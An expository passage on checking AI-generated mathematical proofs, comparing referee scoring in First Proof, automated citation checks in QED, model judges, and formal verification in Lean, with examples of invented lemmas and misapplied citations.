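In the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof had its referees give separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, which means crediting the existing work that a solution relies on. An invented lemma at a crucial step should then lower the correctness score, while a missing credit should lower only the attribution score. The second batch had combined correctness and attribution in a single rating, so "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical gap or a sound proof with bad references.

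Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that, of the five systems, ProofCouncil had nine correct solutions, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. MerLean is an academic harness that also uses Astra, and Humanize runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3.

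First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing rather than a wrong answer. If a correct solution scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, submitting raises the expected score only when the solution is more than 50% likely to be correct. The Open Proof Corpus did not give provers this incentive to withhold doubtful proofs.

Only Siege made much use of this option, declining five problems. Three of the five solutions it submitted were correct, a slightly lower share than the seven out of ten for Astra, which answered every problem. The sample is small, and because the two systems use different models, the comparison does not test the scoring rule.

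Access to the literature may also matter less on these problems than expected. *Continual Graph Memory* describes a system called Ansatz, which used Astra as its main model and solved nine of the same ten problems with web search turned off. A language model graded Ansatz by comparing its conclusions with the published answers and did not review the proofs, so the result is not directly comparable with ProofCouncil's nine. The grading also recorded whether a conclusion depended on cited results that the run could not check. A prover without web access can still cite papers from memory, but neither it nor its own checker can open them.

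### Five checks on every citation

The QED system automates much of what the referees did. For every citation, it checks that the link works, that the title and authors match, that the source contains the stated result, that the wording matches, and that the result's conditions hold in the proof. Its developers reported that models without these checks had high rates of citation errors, and that their faults included a key step resting on unpublished notes.

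The first two checks establish that the source exists, so they would pass ChatGPT's reference to Guth's paper. The third check should catch that reference, as well as a fault in Momus's answer to a question about von Neumann algebras, a type of algebra of infinite matrices. Momus invented a definition of the property it had to prove, and cited a paper written before the concept was defined for these algebras.

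The fourth check, on wording, is meant to catch errors like one in ChatGPT's answer about the heat equation. ChatGPT quoted a result as true everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning it can fail on a set of probability zero. Those possible failures were the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error, but someone comparing the two statements word by word has a fair chance of seeing it.

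The fifth check takes the most mathematical skill. Momus cited Schwartz's theorem to settle the question about Möbius bands. The theorem is genuine and contains the right number, but it covers only maps that preserve lengths, and the maps in the problem do not preserve them. A checker has to understand both the problem and the source to see the mismatch. The corpus rule leaves this work entirely to the judge, whereas QED requires the checker to do it as a separate task for each citation.

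All five checks could succeed even if the source's own proof assumed the statement in question, so they don't rule out circularity. They also don't test whether the source is correct, and they can only be applied to a claim that has a citation. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem in algebraic combinatorics described some results from recent papers as "standard". The bibliography included the papers, but the text did not indicate which one supported which claim, so the referees found the proof harder to check.

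QED accepted 17 proofs out of 214, and experts confirmed all 17. This is a good record, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs QED accepts were unsound, 17 accepted proofs would all be sound about 5% of the time. The result also doesn't show how many of the other 197 proofs were sound. Tests of QED's individual components covered only two cases, too few to tell how much of its accuracy comes from the citation checks.

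### Citations that a judge may refuse

Some judges require more than a source that supports the claim. Strict step-level verification, a method from June 2026, rejects papers that the prover found merely to force a proof through. This is a sensible response to citations like ChatGPT's "Quoted Theorem". But the judge has to infer why a paper was cited, and a legitimate citation can look similar, since a prover that needs Defant's formula for the stack-sorting problem will also search for a paper that gets it past the hard step. Defant's paper, unlike Guth's, contains the result it is cited for, and QED's checks test for this directly.

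The review prompt in the study of 200 randomly sampled conjectures, by Jenne and colleagues, instead treats proofs that rest on outside results the prover has not fully supplied as a separate case. The reader learns that the argument works if the outside result is sound, and can then decide whether to rely on that result. A plain verdict of correct or incorrect would hide this information.

A fresh copy of the same model passed 84% of the proposed answers in that study. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the copy may miss the same errors as the original. To measure accuracy, experts would have to grade a sample of the same answers, including some that the copy rejected.

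*OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses four different models to judge work on open problems. The judges may check sources and repeat calculations, but they must assess the argument as written, without filling in a missing lemma. A strong judge may be able to prove the lemma and so overlook that the prover did not. The judges can call an answer solved, partial or unsolved. A partial answer must establish something relevant beyond what the problem supplied, so reducing the problem to an unproved lemma could count as partial, but not as solved.

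Self-checking is weaker than any of these arrangements. In one experiment in *Continual Graph Memory*, provers reviewed their own intermediate results and rejected only 3 of 831 (0.4%). A separate AI checker then examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20 (10%). The 206 were not a random sample, so 10% is not an estimate for the whole set, but it is much higher than the provers' own rejection rate.

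Errors like these matter more when a system builds up its own literature, citing earlier results from its notes. In the same project, an AI checker accepted a proof of the graceful tree conjecture for every tree with at most seven leaves. The conjecture concerns numbering the points of a tree (a network without loops) so that the differences along its edges are 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no repeats. The proof depends on 1,587 earlier results that the system had accepted, and nobody has read it. If each of those results independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 20%.

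### A checked library in place of fame

Formal proof removes the need to judge sources. A prover working in Lean may use any theorem that is in Mathlib, Lean's main library, or that it proves itself, whether or not the theorem is well known. For example, it can use by name the fact that convergent sequences are bounded, which is in Mathlib but has no Wikipedia article of its own. It cannot use a famous theorem until somebody has proved it in Lean.

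All four checks on a citation become automatic when the proof is written in Lean. Lean reports an error if the cited theorem does not exist. It takes the theorem's statement from the library, so the prover cannot misquote it. The prover must supply a proof of each condition. Circularity is impossible because Lean accepts a theorem only after checking everything it uses.

In Mathlib's version of Bertrand's postulate, for example, for every whole number m other than 0 there is a prime p with m < p ≤ 2m. To use this to prove that n! is not a square, the prover can take m to be half of n, rounded down, but must prove that m is not 0. That is impossible when n is 1, and the claim is false in that case because 1! = 1 is a square. In an informal proof, a judge has to remember to check that case.

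A prover that uses a library can still leave the hard work to others. Mathlib contains a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3, so a prover could use it to show that the cube root of 2 is irrational. Lean would accept the argument, and circularity would not be a concern. But the proof would be no better evidence of the prover's ability than the same argument written in prose.

Until recently, the main objection to formal proof was the labour of writing it. OpenAI's work on the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, shows how much this has changed. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026 and had put it into Lean by the next day. OpenAI published the informal and Lean versions on 26 October. Lean checks whether the steps are valid, so no one has to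 follow the research-level analysis and trace each result the proof uses, as a judge of the informal version would.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined 372 results that OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired another fourteen, which Leech et al. regard as normal for research mathematics. For the results without a Lean proof, readers still have to check the citations in one of the older ways.

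### What people still have to check

Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person must confirm that the statement is the intended one. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had done this for OpenAI's 372 results. SiliconANGLE had made the same point in August about ten earlier OpenAI results.

A wrong formal statement can differ only slightly from the right one. In the first batch, Paul Nelson asked whether a single function W works for every representation in an infinite class. If the translator swapped the quantifiers, so that W could depend on the representation, the formal statement would be the easier problem that some ChatGPT answers solved by mistake. Lean would then certify a correct proof of that problem, even though it didn't answer Nelson's question. Similarly, if the translator left out Lauren Williams's ban on processes defined by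 the target distribution, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm would be a valid answer to her question.

Definitions need the same care. In a field that Mathlib does not cover, the prover may have to write the definitions itself, and Lean cannot check whether they match what mathematicians mean by the words. If somebody wrote Momus's invented definition in valid Lean code, it would cause no error message, and the theorem about it might even be true.

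Formal code can also contain an unsupported premise, but the premise is easier to see. For example, the false claim that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field invalidated one of the answers to Hairer's question. In Lean, a prover could not just call this claim a fundamental result. It could make the claim a hypothesis, and Lean would accept the theorem "if the measures are equivalent, then the answer follows", but the hypothesis would be visible in the theorem's statement. If the prover added the claim as an axiom instead, it would appear in the list of axioms that Lean can print for any proof.

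*ProofLoom* (2026) describes a seven-point grading scale, based on these dangers, that two Lean experts devised for formalisations of optimisation research. A formalisation with no recognisable version of the original theorem can earn at most 1 point, one with the wrong conclusion at most 3, and one that assumes a central step at most 5. All of these may compile without errors. A human reviewer and an AI reviewer score each formalisation separately, and a second human settles any disagreement.

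The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Fukui explains that people had publicly agreed on its formal statement before the proof existed, so nobody could adjust it to suit the proof. Afterwards, people used software to confirm that the proof reached exactly that statement. An obscure lemma from a new preprint will rarely have an agreed formal version, so the reader has to compare the code with the original wording.

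Even when a statement is correct, other work remains. Fukui lists five functions of refereeing and finds that a proof assistant such as Lean performs one of them and part of a second. People still have to assess credit and clarity. The first readable guides to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis reduced its central inequality to a list of assumptions that the guides did not prove. Someone who wants to understand the proof, and not only know that it is valid, still depends on an explanation with gaps.

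### Cost, coverage and trust

Expert refereeing takes by far the most human time of these approaches. If all thirty referees worked on both days of the second batch's grading meeting, they spent about one and a half person-days on each solution. Each corpus judge graded around fourteen proofs a day, so each of First Proof's solutions took roughly twenty times as much labour. First Proof's solutions were also much harder, so the citation rule accounts for only part of the difference.

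| Approach | Cost of checking | What the prover may use | What remains to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known-theorem rule | A minute or two to look up each theorem, plus reading the proof | Mostly named results with encyclopedia pages | That famous theorems are true, and that the judge compared their conditions with the proof |
| First Proof's refereeing | About a day and a half of expert time per solution | Published articles and preprints | That the cited papers are right, and that the referees noticed any false or missing citation |
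| QED's five checks | Computer time, plus expert time to confirm accepted proofs | Sources that the checker can open | That the cited papers are right, and that the AI checker read them correctly |
| Formal proof in Lean | Computer time, plus expert time to read the statement and definitions | The library, and whatever the prover proves itself | That the formal statement is the intended one, and that Lean's kernel is sound |

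Some of the cost can fall on the prover instead of the judge. In the third batch, ProofCouncil cost about $189 per problem and GPT-6 Astra less than $4. ProofCouncil solved two more problems and had adequate citations in three more solutions. Its cost per problem is low compared with that of a day of an expert's time, but it would be a lot to spend on each of the corpus's 5,062 proofs.

The work a person must do to check a formal proof depends on the length of its statement and definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Mathlib, apart from the definition of the zeta function.
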